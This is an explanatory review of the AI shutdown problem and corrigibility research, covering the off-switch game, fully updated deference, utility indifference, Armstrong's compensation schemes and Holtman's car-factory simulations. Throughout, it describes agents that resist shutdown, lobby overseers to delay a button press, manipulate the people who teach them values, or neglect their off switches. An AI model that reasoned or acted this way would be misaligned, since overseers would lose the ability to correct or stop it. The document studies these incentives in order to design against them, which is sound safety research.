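# Combining value learning with shutdown indifference: counterfactual and utility-preserving designs

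## What a shutdown button asks of a machine that learns its goal

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that pursues a goal competently and still lets people switch it off. It arises for any agent that chooses actions by their expected results. An agent can't advance its goal after it has been shut down, so under almost any objective it will rate continuing to run above being shut down. It will then also rate highly actions that prevent shutdown, such as disabling the switch, misleading the person operating it or copying itself to another computer, even without an instinct of self-preservation. Theorists call an agent corrigible if it does not resist, evade or bring about its own correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the field.

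Some designs use value learning, in which the agent infers what people want from their behaviour, answers or corrections instead of being given a finished objective. An agent that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them stop it, since they may know better. Other designs use indifference, in which the designer sets up the agent's scoring so that its expected score does not depend on whether anyone presses the button. Both approaches have known weaknesses. Deference based on uncertainty fades as the agent learns, and an indifferent agent may neglect the button or gamble on whether it will be pressed. Several later designs try to combine the two approaches by keeping the objective open to revision and having the agent plan as if pressing the button would not affect its score.

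### Deference from uncertainty

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) present the case for uncertainty as a small game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It aims to maximise that value but knows only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed, for U, or presses the off switch, for 0.

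A perfectly rational human who knows U presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good cases and turns the bad ones into zeros. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of these two amounts:

E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), the good that the robot would forgo by switching itself off;

E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0), the harm that it would risk by acting at once.

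Neither amount can be negative. Both are positive as long as the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, so even a robot that is nearly certain about the plan still waits.

The advantage of waiting for an overseer's approval shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that it has read human wishes correctly. Suppose a plan is worth +10 if the agent has read them correctly and −10 if it has not. At 60% confidence, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while waiting for an overseer who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. At 99% confidence, the values are 9.8 and 9.9, so waiting gains only 0.1. If the overseer errs 2% of the time, whether by stopping a good plan or approving a bad one, the value of waiting falls to about 9.7, so the agent does better to act without asking. At 60% confidence, the same error rate hardly matters, because waiting is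 still worth 5.8, compared with 2 for acting at once.

The example generalizes to any confidence p of at least one half and any overseer error rate e. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better only when 1 − p is greater than e, meaning the agent thinks it is more likely to be wrong than its overseer is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar balance for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

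Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets a plan of a given value proceed, and π′ is the slope of that curve, so E[π′] measures how closely the human's decisions track the plan's value. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The product σ² · E[π′] is the value of the information in the human's decision, which shrinks as the variance σ² does. The product |μ| · Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a case where the human's decision carries little useful information is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can judge what it should do but the toddler can't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

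An obvious fix is to keep the robot artificially unsure, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this numerically. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it lowered the value the robot delivered. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### How learning wears deference away

In the off-switch game, the robot decides only once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot over many rounds. A human gives orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers her preferences from them and chooses whether to obey. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot obeys less as its estimate of her preferences improves, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.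 They count this as a gain because the robot serves her better than her own orders would, but this is true only if its estimate is good.

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop an agent from asking a human first. In its example, an agent called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's beliefs about what the booking is worth to her are spread evenly from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she wants it. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her real preference. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, whether through a bad line, a lie or self-deception, Rob does better not to ask. Neth argues that this is consistent with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an ideal maximiser of expected utility never expects to lose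 by receiving free information. The theorem applies when Rob can listen to Alice's answer and still book the hotel regardless, whereas deferring means giving up the option to ignore her. How far Rob defers therefore depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with, and Neth doubts that a correct prior over human preferences is any easier to write down than a correct objective. That seems right, and it is a problem for a scheme whose appeal was that nobody had to get the objective right in advance.

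Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain about human values stops deferring once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay, explains the reasoning. Suppose people try to switch off an agent that does not know which of several objectives they hold. If it acts on a guess, it will probably be wrong. If it lets them switch it off, they will pursue the right objective themselves, which scores better than a guess. But it can also refuse, study them until further study is not worth the trouble, and then pursue the objective it has found. By the agent's own estimate, this third option scores best. In the essay's example, the agent aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's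 favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, and once they answer, it has no further reason to defer to them.

Yudkowsky adds that the problem can arise before the agent has finished learning. If the agent can foresee having all the evidence worth having, it has reason to protect itself now so that it is still running then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this at the end of their paper. Their result assumes that the press is the robot's only source of information about the objective, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with Yudkowsky over whether deference that fades in this way is a defect.

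Deference can also fail well before the agent has learned everything. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an ordinary programming mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider class of games that includes the off-switch game.) The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With 10% probability, however, someone has entered the wrong sign, and the agent scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever evidence it sees about θ, even while it is still uncertain about θ. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 on average across all games, which is more than the 2 points the human can gain at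 best.

Letting the human order a shutdown after the risky action does not help, because the faulty agent prefers carrying on to shutting down. Carey then hard-coded the agent to shut down when ordered. Now the human can order the safe action and, if the agent disobeys, order a shutdown, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But if the agent can take a route that gives nobody the chance to order a shutdown, the faulty version takes it and the losses return.

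Carey's agent is uncertain only among objectives that exclude the true one, so no amount of evidence can lead it to the truth. Milli and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem. A robot obeys less than it should when its model lacks a feature that the human cares about, and obeys more when its model has superfluous features. They proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for an initial period and then checks whether its model predicted the human's orders. Carey responded with an agent that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the check, and from then on carries out the bad action.

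Even with a rational human and a correct model, an assistant may do better not to ask the human if each side knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a case in which an assistant must delete some files. The human knows which operating system is running, but only the assistant knows which system the deletion code suits. The human's yes or no then no longer separates good plans from bad ones, and under the best joint policy the assistant decides without asking on some observations.

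### The button problem and indifference

Soares and colleagues approached shutdown from the other side. Their agent has nothing to learn about its goal. It has a normal objective, which it pursues before anyone presses the button and which the programmers do not fully trust, and a shutdown objective, which it pursues afterwards. The task is to combine them into one objective that meets these requirements:

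1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press by other means.
4. It has reason to build successors and sub-agents (agents that it creates, or turns itself into by modifying itself) only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it pursues the normal objective.

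Thornley (2024) later gave a shorter list of requirements in *The Shutdown Problem*. The agent should shut down when its button is pressed, should neither prevent nor cause a press, and should otherwise be competent. His list does not mention successors.

The simplest combination scores the agent by the normal objective unless the shutdown button is pressed, and by the shutdown objective if it is. It fails because the two scores will almost never match. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from an uninterrupted run and 0 from a shutdown, and the chance of a press is one half. Its expected score is 50. If giving up 5 points to talk the programmers out of pressing cuts that chance to one tenth, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. If a shutdown is worth 200 instead, the agent will give up points to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button may do deliberate harm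 so that the programmers press it. No fixed shutdown score removes both the incentive to prevent a press and the incentive to cause one, because the value of an uninterrupted run changes with the agent's prospects.

Stuart Armstrong proposed to let the number move as well. His idea, in the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, pays the agent a compensating term when someone presses the button, equal to the value that the agent loses by the change of objective. Write N for the normal objective, S for the shutdown objective and a for what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed. The compensating term is

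f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a].

After a press, the agent receives S + f(a). It can no longer change f(a), so it maximizes S by shutting down. Before the press, the expected value of S + f(a) given a press is E[S | press; a] + E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a], which simplifies to E[N | no press; a]. The agent expects the same value if there is no press, so it will not give up any expected utility merely to change the probability of a press.

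The known failures of indifference all follow from that remaining expression, E[N | no press; a], which no longer includes the shutdown objective or the probability of a press.

Soares and colleagues proved that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues N and believes the button will never be pressed. Some designers want this behavior. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list "effective disbelief" in an event among the aims of such methods, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls it ignorance and treats it as a separate route to accepting shutdown. But the agent makes no preparations for shutdown, however little effort they would take and however likely shutdown is.

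The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If one action is better than another under N by any margin, the agent takes it, even if it destroys the agent's ability to shut down. In one of Carey's games, the shutdown reward equals what the agent would have received by continuing from the point where the human can stop it. The agent accepts shutdown if avoiding that point would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the point if doing so would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because the button's parts or computing time are useful for something else.

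The agent is just as careless about whatever it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy construction machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it would not use any computing time to do so. Penalising runaway machinery in the shutdown objective does not help, because the compensating term grows by exactly the amount of the penalty. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online wiki article, applies the same reasoning to an agent that can rewrite its own code. Deleting the shutdown function would be disastrous if someone pressed the button, but the agent expects full compensation for the disaster, so it does not keep the function.

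One strange failure involves a gamble. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But suppose it can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The expression counts only the cases without a press, and in those the coin always lands heads, so building the arm scores 10. The agent behaves as if arranging to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Conversely, if people tend to press the button after what the agent regards as very good news, it has reason to change that tendency or the people themselves.

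Soares and colleagues thought the gamble might be avoided if the agent reasoned about what would happen if the button were not pressed, instead of simply conditioning on its not being pressed. The problem of successors looked harder to them, because the method itself works by compensating the agent for lost shutdown value. They also saw a conflict between their requirements. An agent that pursues N in all other respects will not accept a loss to keep its successors obedient, while one that accepts any loss will spend its time checking that it can still shut down. Nobody had specified how large a loss the agent should accept. Thornley has since proved that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they lose something by doing so, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to one poorly chosen formula.

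### Three things called learning

The word "learning" covers three processes in this literature, and a claim that an agent "learns and stays correctable" can be true of one and false of another. A gardening machine may learn that the soil is dry, which is a fact about the world and doesn't change its goal. Its owner may correct its goal by telling it to grow flowers instead of vegetables. Or the machine may notice that she spends her evenings by the flower beds and conclude that she wanted flowers all along, inferring a goal from evidence by a rule it had from the start.

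An agent can treat a press of the shutdown button as a fact about the world, a correction or evidence. As a fact, the press means that the motor will stop, so an agent whose goal requires the motor will try to prevent it. As a correction, the press replaces one objective with another, and the designer has to remove the agent's incentive to keep the old one, which is the purpose of indifference methods. In the off-switch game, the press is evidence that the agent's plan was bad, and the agent prefers to allow it as long as it can learn something from it.

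Arbital's article calls the button the simplest case of learning values from observation, since the designer must make an objective depend on something the agent observes without giving the agent a reason to tamper with it. But inferring a goal does not make an agent open to correction. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to steer it by voicing displeasure. The agent will learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people. The error is in the rule it uses to turn evidence into a goal, and under that rule an objection to the rule itself does not count as evidence. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the attitude this agent lacks, which is to regard its own design as possibly flawed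 without treating that possibility as one more uncertainty to average over before acting.

### What to ask of a combined design

A test of whether an agent still accepts shutdown after learning its goal should use an agent that is at least 99% confident of that goal, with an overseer who sometimes errs and a model that may not include the true goal. Carey suggested that a small module, simple enough to verify, should be able to override the agent's actions. Under this standard, the agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when the rest of the program contains serious mistakes.

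Equal scores with and without a press do not ensure that the agent leaves the button alone. As the examples of the coin and the mechanical arm show, an agent can be indifferent to the press itself and still gain by tying it to something else. It also matters whether shutdown behaviour survives in the agent's successors, the machines it programs and its own rewritten code, and how much the agent will give up to preserve it.

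An objective that depends on people's answers may reward the agent for influencing those answers. Neth notes that Rob might benefit from changing Alice's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and an off switch that works perfectly would not prevent that.

Finally, value learning and shutdown indifference conflict over whether the agent still has a reason to ask. In the first example, waiting was worth 6 and acting was worth 2. Waiting was worth more only because a press would come in just the cases where the plan was bad. If the designer removes the press from the agent's model, so that every announced plan goes ahead, waiting is also worth 2, and any loss from delay makes acting the better choice. If N is the plan's value to the human, the compensating term instead overvalues waiting, at 10, because it counts only the cases without a press, which with a perfect overseer are the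 good ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which a machine serves human preferences that it has to learn. It requires that preferences about the shutdown instruction and preferences about everything else not depend on each other. A design that meets this condition must give the agent some reason besides the prospect of a press to consult people.

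## Armstrong's compensation for agents whose values change

A shutdown button changes an agent's objective once, but an agent that learns its values from people may change objective many times. Before each change, its current values give it a reason to interfere. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised indifference for off switches and then applied it to this kind of learning.

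Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent's interference with the process that teaches it values. An agent that can predict what its teachers will say can also influence what they say. It can choose whom to ask, question them when they are tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases, it can threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it wants. Starting the agent without any values doesn't help, because it then has no reason to do anything, including learn.

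### Cake or Death

Armstrong's example is an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each view a probability of 50%. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer which is right, without penalty. If baking cakes is right, each cake scores 1 and deaths score 0. If killing people is right, each death scores 1 and cakes score 0.

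The agent goes wrong if it judges its future actions by its present values, under which one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake the cake half the time and cause the deaths half the time, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, for 1.5, so it avoids asking. In *Cake, or death!*, an earlier blog post, Armstrong corrected this by scoring each outcome by the values that are right in that outcome. The cake then counts for 1 and the deaths for 3, so asking is worth 2 and the agent asks. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

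Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w).

Here w runs over possible worlds and e is the evidence so far. The inner sum runs over candidate utility functions u, which assign scores to worlds, and C(u) means that u is the correct one.

The corrected formula still fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the programmer would say "cake", but its values change only when it hears the word. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up anything less than 1.5 points to get the answer.

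Ordinary beliefs about facts don't have this defect. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability and knows what it will believe after looking believes it already. Armstrong asked the same of values: no action should change the probability that the agent expects to give to any utility function. He then found a case that this rule misses. Suppose the agent can make three units of either cake or death and one unit of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It expects 1.5, because it will make three of whatever is easy. Now a reliable source is about to reveal that the right option is the hard one. The news leaves cake and death at 50% each, so it satisfies the rule, but it lowers the agent's expected score to 1, and the agent will try not to hear it. The full condition therefore has to hold given any fact h:

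E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h), for every u, a and h.

A probability distribution over utility functions solves the problem as long as the agent can't expect its own actions to push that distribution in a chosen direction. An agent that uses the formula and meets this condition gains nothing by steering its own learning, and it still asks about values when the answer would help it act better.

Armstrong doubted that this solution was usable. Nobody knew how to build a general agent that met the condition, and he thought that requiring it for every fact might be too strong. A commenter on his 2014 blog post *Proper value learning through indifference* explained the practical difficulty. The condition is easy to meet if the agent is learning about something that neither it nor its programmers can affect, but nobody can yet define human values in that way. It is much easier to point an early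 system at an input that its programmers control, but the agent can affect that input too. Armstrong turned to this second case, and later work on uninfluenceable learning returned to the first.

### Paying for the change

His second design gives the agent a definite goal at every moment and extends the compensating term from a button press to every change of goal. In the notation of Armstrong and O'Rourke, an agent that moves from reward R to reward R′ receives a one-off payment of

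V(R) − V(R′).

When an agent's reward changes from R to R′, Armstrong's method compensates it with V(R) − V(R′), which the agent calculates at the moment of the change. V(R) is the most the agent could still expect to score under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects to score under the new one. If V(R) is 100 and V(R′) is 30, the agent receives 70. Its expected total is then 100 whether or not the change happens, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change.

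The compensation also removes any reason to influence which goal comes next. If the new goal has an expected value of 250, the compensation is −150 and the total is again 100. If the agent prepares for the change, raising the new goal's expected value from 30 to 60, the compensation falls from 70 to 40. The agent can raise the total only by raising V(R), so, as with the shutdown button, it pursues only R before the change and only R′ after it.

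A case in Armstrong's proof shows that the agent acts as if its goal will not change. Suppose it can collect 5 points under R now or 8 points later, and its goal will change in between. The agent waits, but by the later time it no longer cares about R and collects nothing. The compensation has already credited it with the 8 points. This behavior suits a designer who worries that the agent will grab reward just before each correction, but it leaves the old goal with no points.

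An earlier version of the compensation measured the loss entirely by the agent's old values. For example, someone who gives £10 a day to one charity, and thinks a second charity is a tenth as good, should agree to switch if somebody else gives £9 a day to the first. Armstrong noticed that this fails for an agent whose score itself changes. If the new goal is the old one minus 10 points, the agent would behave exactly as before, so by its old values it loses nothing and receives no compensation. But its score falls by 10, so it resists the change. If the new goal is the old one plus 10, the agent will sacrifice up to 10 points to bring the change about. Subtracting V(R′), the new goal's value on its own scale, cancels the difference.

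The exact balance is fragile because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the compensating term. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′). If the agent subtracts 99% of it, the compensating term in the first example is 70.3 and the total is 100.3. The agent then has some reason to keep the term, but it also has a small incentive to bring about the change and to make the new goal easy. Koen Holtman later developed his own version of the term and tested it in simulations.

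### Three aims and one robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke separate three aims that earlier work on indifference had conflated. The first is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate the event. The second, effective disbelief, is to make the agent act as if an event could never happen. The third, seamless transition, is to make the agent pursue one reward until a certain time and another afterwards, without doing anything beforehand to prepare for the switch or prevent it.

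In their example, a robot at the door of a concert decides who gets a wristband marking them as old enough to drink. Half the guests are old enough, and a guest's looks indicate this correctly two times in three. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of guests afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one.

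Each reward works well alone. The door reward leads the robot to judge guests by their looks, and the bar reward leads it to serve those with wristbands. But a robot that maximises the sum of the two rewards gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly.

To achieve the first aim, the designer can replace "has a wristband" in the bar reward with "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification". That depends only on the guest's age, so handing out more wristbands earns nothing. For effective disbelief, the designer counts the robot's rewards only in the cases where a human checks the guest. The robot still predicts that checks are rare, but it acts as if they were certain, much as a gambler would bet as if a coin must land tails if his winnings didn't count when it landed heads. For a seamless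 transition, the robot works for the door reward at the door and the bar reward at the bar, and receives a compensating reward when it switches between them. A guest with a wristband is worth 1 at the bar, so the compensation subtracts 1, and the extra wristband again earns nothing.

At the door, all three robots now give wristbands only to guests who look old enough. They would act differently if a guest who looks underage came to the bar wearing one. The first robot would refuse to serve the guest because it goes by probable age. The other two would serve the guest, the second because it acts as if a human had checked the wristband, and the third because its new reward depends on wristbands.

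The first method ties the reward to what would have happened under some default behaviour. People therefore can't use the actual event to control the robot, which limits the method's use for shutdown. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second method for that kind of control, which uses events that the robot can't influence and can't tell apart from the real one.

### The world in which the signal fails

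To calculate V(R), the agent needs a definite meaning for "if my goal had not changed". In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong based the comparison on a chance event, preferably a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't affect. In the 2015 design, the signal to change goals passes through a device that almost always transmits it but has a tiny chance of blocking it. V(R) is the utility the agent expects under the old goal if the device blocks the signal.

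This protects the agent from the gamble with the coin and the mechanical arm, in which an agent gained by having its button pressed after bad luck. The two cases it now compares have the same history up to the device. If the coin lands tails, it lands tails in both, so the compensation for a press is the 0 points that tails was worth. Building the arm therefore leaves the expected score at 5.

But the comparison is with a world in which people tried to change the agent's goal and failed. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, a 2016 post by Armstrong, points out that people in that world would try again, try to shut the agent down, or panic because the failure was so improbable. Since the agent maximises V(R), it plans for that world, however unlikely it is. For example, it may have reason to prepare for a second attempt to stop it.

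Armstrong would have preferred a comparison with the world in which people decided to keep the old goal. But the agent can influence that decision, so it can again gain by tying the decision to a gamble. In his example, people will choose goal u or goal v with equal chance, and the agent has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can spend the money to bring the chosen goal to 1. Without the money, u stands at 0 and v at 0.5. If the agent doesn't influence the choice, it expects 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, an average of 0.325. If it instead arranges for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins, u is worth 1 whenever they choose it. The agent then expects 1 if the compensation raises v to match. If the calculation instead holds the odds of the choice at one half, the agent expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is still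 more than the 0.325 it expects without interfering.

Stratified indifference asks, separately for each way the world might be, which goal people would have chosen if the agent had done nothing, and scores that world by that goal. The lottery scheme then earns

- 0.225 from the 90% of worlds where the ticket loses, since v, at 0.5, counts in half of them;
- 0.05 from the 5% where it wins and people would have chosen u anyway;
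- 0.025 from the 5% where it wins and people would have chosen v, because the agent spends the money on u and leaves v at 0.5.

The total is 0.3, less than the 0.325 from leaving people alone. *Simplified explanation of stratification* compares the choice to a sheet of paper on which people have written the agent's true goal. The agent will read the sheet in an hour and could overwrite it first. A stratified agent gains nothing by overwriting it, because it is scored by the goal it would have read if it had left the sheet alone, and its later self would pursue the wrong goal.

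Armstrong soon found that stratified indifference did not do all he intended. *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* describes a case in which one coin decides which goal people choose and another decides which goal is worth 1. By default, the chosen goal is always worth 0. The agent can reverse the second coin so that the chosen goal is always worth 1, and it is rewarded for doing so under stratified indifference. Armstrong thought this behaviour was sensible, but not a form of indifference.

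Stratified indifference, Armstrong's simpler version of the method, has a worse problem with shutdown. A commenter on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* imagined patient people, who would never switch off a machine that had done nothing, and impatient people, who would. The agent tries to find out which kind it is dealing with and shuts down only for the impatient, so it ignores patient people who press the button because it has behaved badly. Armstrong agreed that his model works this way. Since bad behaviour is the main reason for having a shutdown button, stratified indifference can't replace the compensating reward here. The default behaviour could be something other than doing nothing, though. In *Stratified learning and action*, Armstrong suggests a default of studying human values obsessively, so that the agent acts on what it would have concluded if it had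 only studied those values.

### The opening questions, put to the payment

The compensation doesn't depend on the agent's doubt about its goal, so an agent that is 99% confident accepts the change as readily as one that is unsure. It also doesn't matter whether the overseer errs or whether the agent's model includes the true goal. Armstrong's design therefore avoids the problem of fully updated deference by never having the agent consider whether the new goal is better. A reader of the 2014 post objected that this is not value learning at all, since the agent merely lets people feed values into it and would let a saboteur do the same. Armstrong answered that the compensation applies only to changes made through a specified process, such as certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent will resist any others. Safety then depends on specifying the process well, because the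 agent will accept bad changes to its goal if the process is badly specified.

The design does no better than the shutdown version on upkeep and successors, as Armstrong concedes, though he hoped that a small adjustment would fix this. The agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and Armstrong thinks indifference requires this. Carey proposed a different baseline for the related problem of agents that avoid the button altogether. An agent that is shut down would receive the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

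The agent also has no reason to ask about its values. *Learning values versus indifference* describes the trade-off. An agent that is uncertain of its values wants to learn them and to protect the means of learning, but is tempted to manipulate the result. An indifferent agent has neither the motive to learn nor the temptation to manipulate. Armstrong proposed adding the motive back through a separate, adjustable module, whose effects designers could estimate because the agent's other incentives are balanced. But even a modest motive can lead the agent to provoke corrections. If the module awards 2 points for each correction, the agent will give up almost 2 points of its current goal to provoke one.

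## Holtman's correction term and the car factory simulations

Armstrong set out his compensating reward in formulas and thought experiments. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, tested a version of it in a simulated agent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first released in 2019) presents the result as a safety layer that designers can add to any agent that maximises a score. Holtman developed the simulator, the mathematical model and the proofs together, revising each when he found problems in the others.

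### The car factory

In the simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars or do nothing. It can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby people for an earlier or later press of a button that stops petrol car production. People like petrol cars at first but then discover their disadvantages. If the agent doesn't lobby, they press the button at the end of the sixth step. A petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the press and −2 after it. An electric car always earns 1. The shutdown objective here is therefore to build something else, and the agent keeps running after the press.

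Holtman varies the agent's lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the button press. This number represents the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and people's ability to resist it. The agent doesn't learn. It predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator and picks the plan with the highest score, with each point worth a tenth less for every step of delay. The simulations therefore show which behaviour the scoring rewards, but they don't test whether a trained system would learn it.

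Without a correction, the agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press. Each lobbying action means making one fewer petrol car, which loses 2 points, but each step of delay earns 20 points instead of 10. With a lobbying power of 0.2, the agent lobbies once and delays the press by one step. At 1.0, it lobbies in every step from the sixth until almost the end, so the press comes only when the factory closes. At 5.0, it needs to lobby in only one step out of five, and the press never comes.

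Holtman first shows that a designer can remove this incentive by changing one number. If an electric car earns 2 points after the press, ten electric cars are worth as much as ten petrol cars were before it, and the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 points it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But the designer has to find the exact number before switching the agent on. If people choose it when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about their choice.

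### Calculating the balance at the press

Holtman follows Armstrong in having the agent calculate the balance itself when the press comes. His correction term, f_c, is a single payment in the step of the press:

f_c = V(N, x) − V(S, x).

Here x is the state of the world when the button is pressed. V(N, x) is the utility that an agent with the normal objective N would expect from that state onwards, and V(S, x) is the corresponding value for an agent with the shutdown objective S.

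If the button in the factory is pressed at the end of the sixth step, 19 steps remain. With the discount, an agent that kept building petrol cars under the normal objective would earn about 173 points over those steps, while one that builds electric cars under the shutdown objective earns about 86.5. The correction adds the difference of 86.5, so the agent's total from the press onwards is 173, the same as it would have earned without a press. Each lobbying action still loses the agent 2 points and no longer gains it anything.

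The correction term eliminated lobbying at every lobbying power Holtman tested. At 5.0, as at 0.2, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the button press and then builds electric cars. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, got the same result with a later version of the design at eight lobbying powers from 0 to 5. The corrected agent is also indifferent to how long people take to notice a problem, argue about it and decide, whereas the uncorrected agent gains from every delay.

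The formula that Soares and colleagues analysed did worse in the same factory. It calculates, from the step before the press, what the agent would earn on the condition that nobody presses. This agent can predict the press with certainty, so the condition has zero probability and the value is undefined. When Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, the agent lobbied for a later press. He then dropped the conditions from the formula. This stopped the lobbying at low lobbying strengths, but from 1.0 upwards the agent lobbied for an earlier press because the formula counted the last step before the press twice. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 points under the normal objective and −18 under the shutdown objective, so an agent that lobbied in that step collected a bonus of 36 points, and discounting made the bonus worth more if it came earlier. Holtman's new term avoids both problems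 by starting its calculation at the press.

### A reward function that the agent can lose

Many models of agents place the reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the modelled agent puts no effort into protecting it. Holtman calls such a reward function Platonic. A real agent's objective is data in a machine, which the agent, people or an accident could change. Holtman therefore divides each state of the world into the reward function stored in the agent's core and everything else.

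The agent's value function then scores its whole future by the reward function it has now, but predicts its later actions from whichever reward function its core will hold at that time. A change to the core that would make the agent act differently later usually lowers the score, so the agent avoids it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had proved in 2016 that such agents have an incentive to keep their later reward functions equivalent to the present one.

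Holtman tested this by letting the corrected agent rewrite its own reward function in the third step. The agent is indifferent to a rewrite that makes an electric car worth less than 2 points before the button press, because it would go on building petrol cars. It refuses the rewrite if the value is 2 points or more. It also protects its shutdown objective, which it will need only after the press. It refuses a rewrite that makes petrol cars worth 1 point or more under that objective, since it might then build them.

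This answers part of the objection that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its shutdown function. In Arbital's version, the agent expects full compensation for whatever goes wrong after a press, but Holtman's term compensates it only for the loss that an intact shutdown agent would suffer. If the agent has corrupted its shutdown objective and keeps building petrol cars after the press, the cars earn −173 points over the remaining 19 steps under the original scoring. The correction still adds only 86.5, so the total is −86.5 instead of 173. Holtman proved that the agent prefers to leave its shutdown objective alone whenever there is some chance of a press.

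Holtman at first attributed part of Soares and colleagues' negative result to the Platonic model, but later said he no longer fully supported this explanation. He now thinks they went wrong by using a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual, which calculates what would happen if one changed the situation without changing its past.

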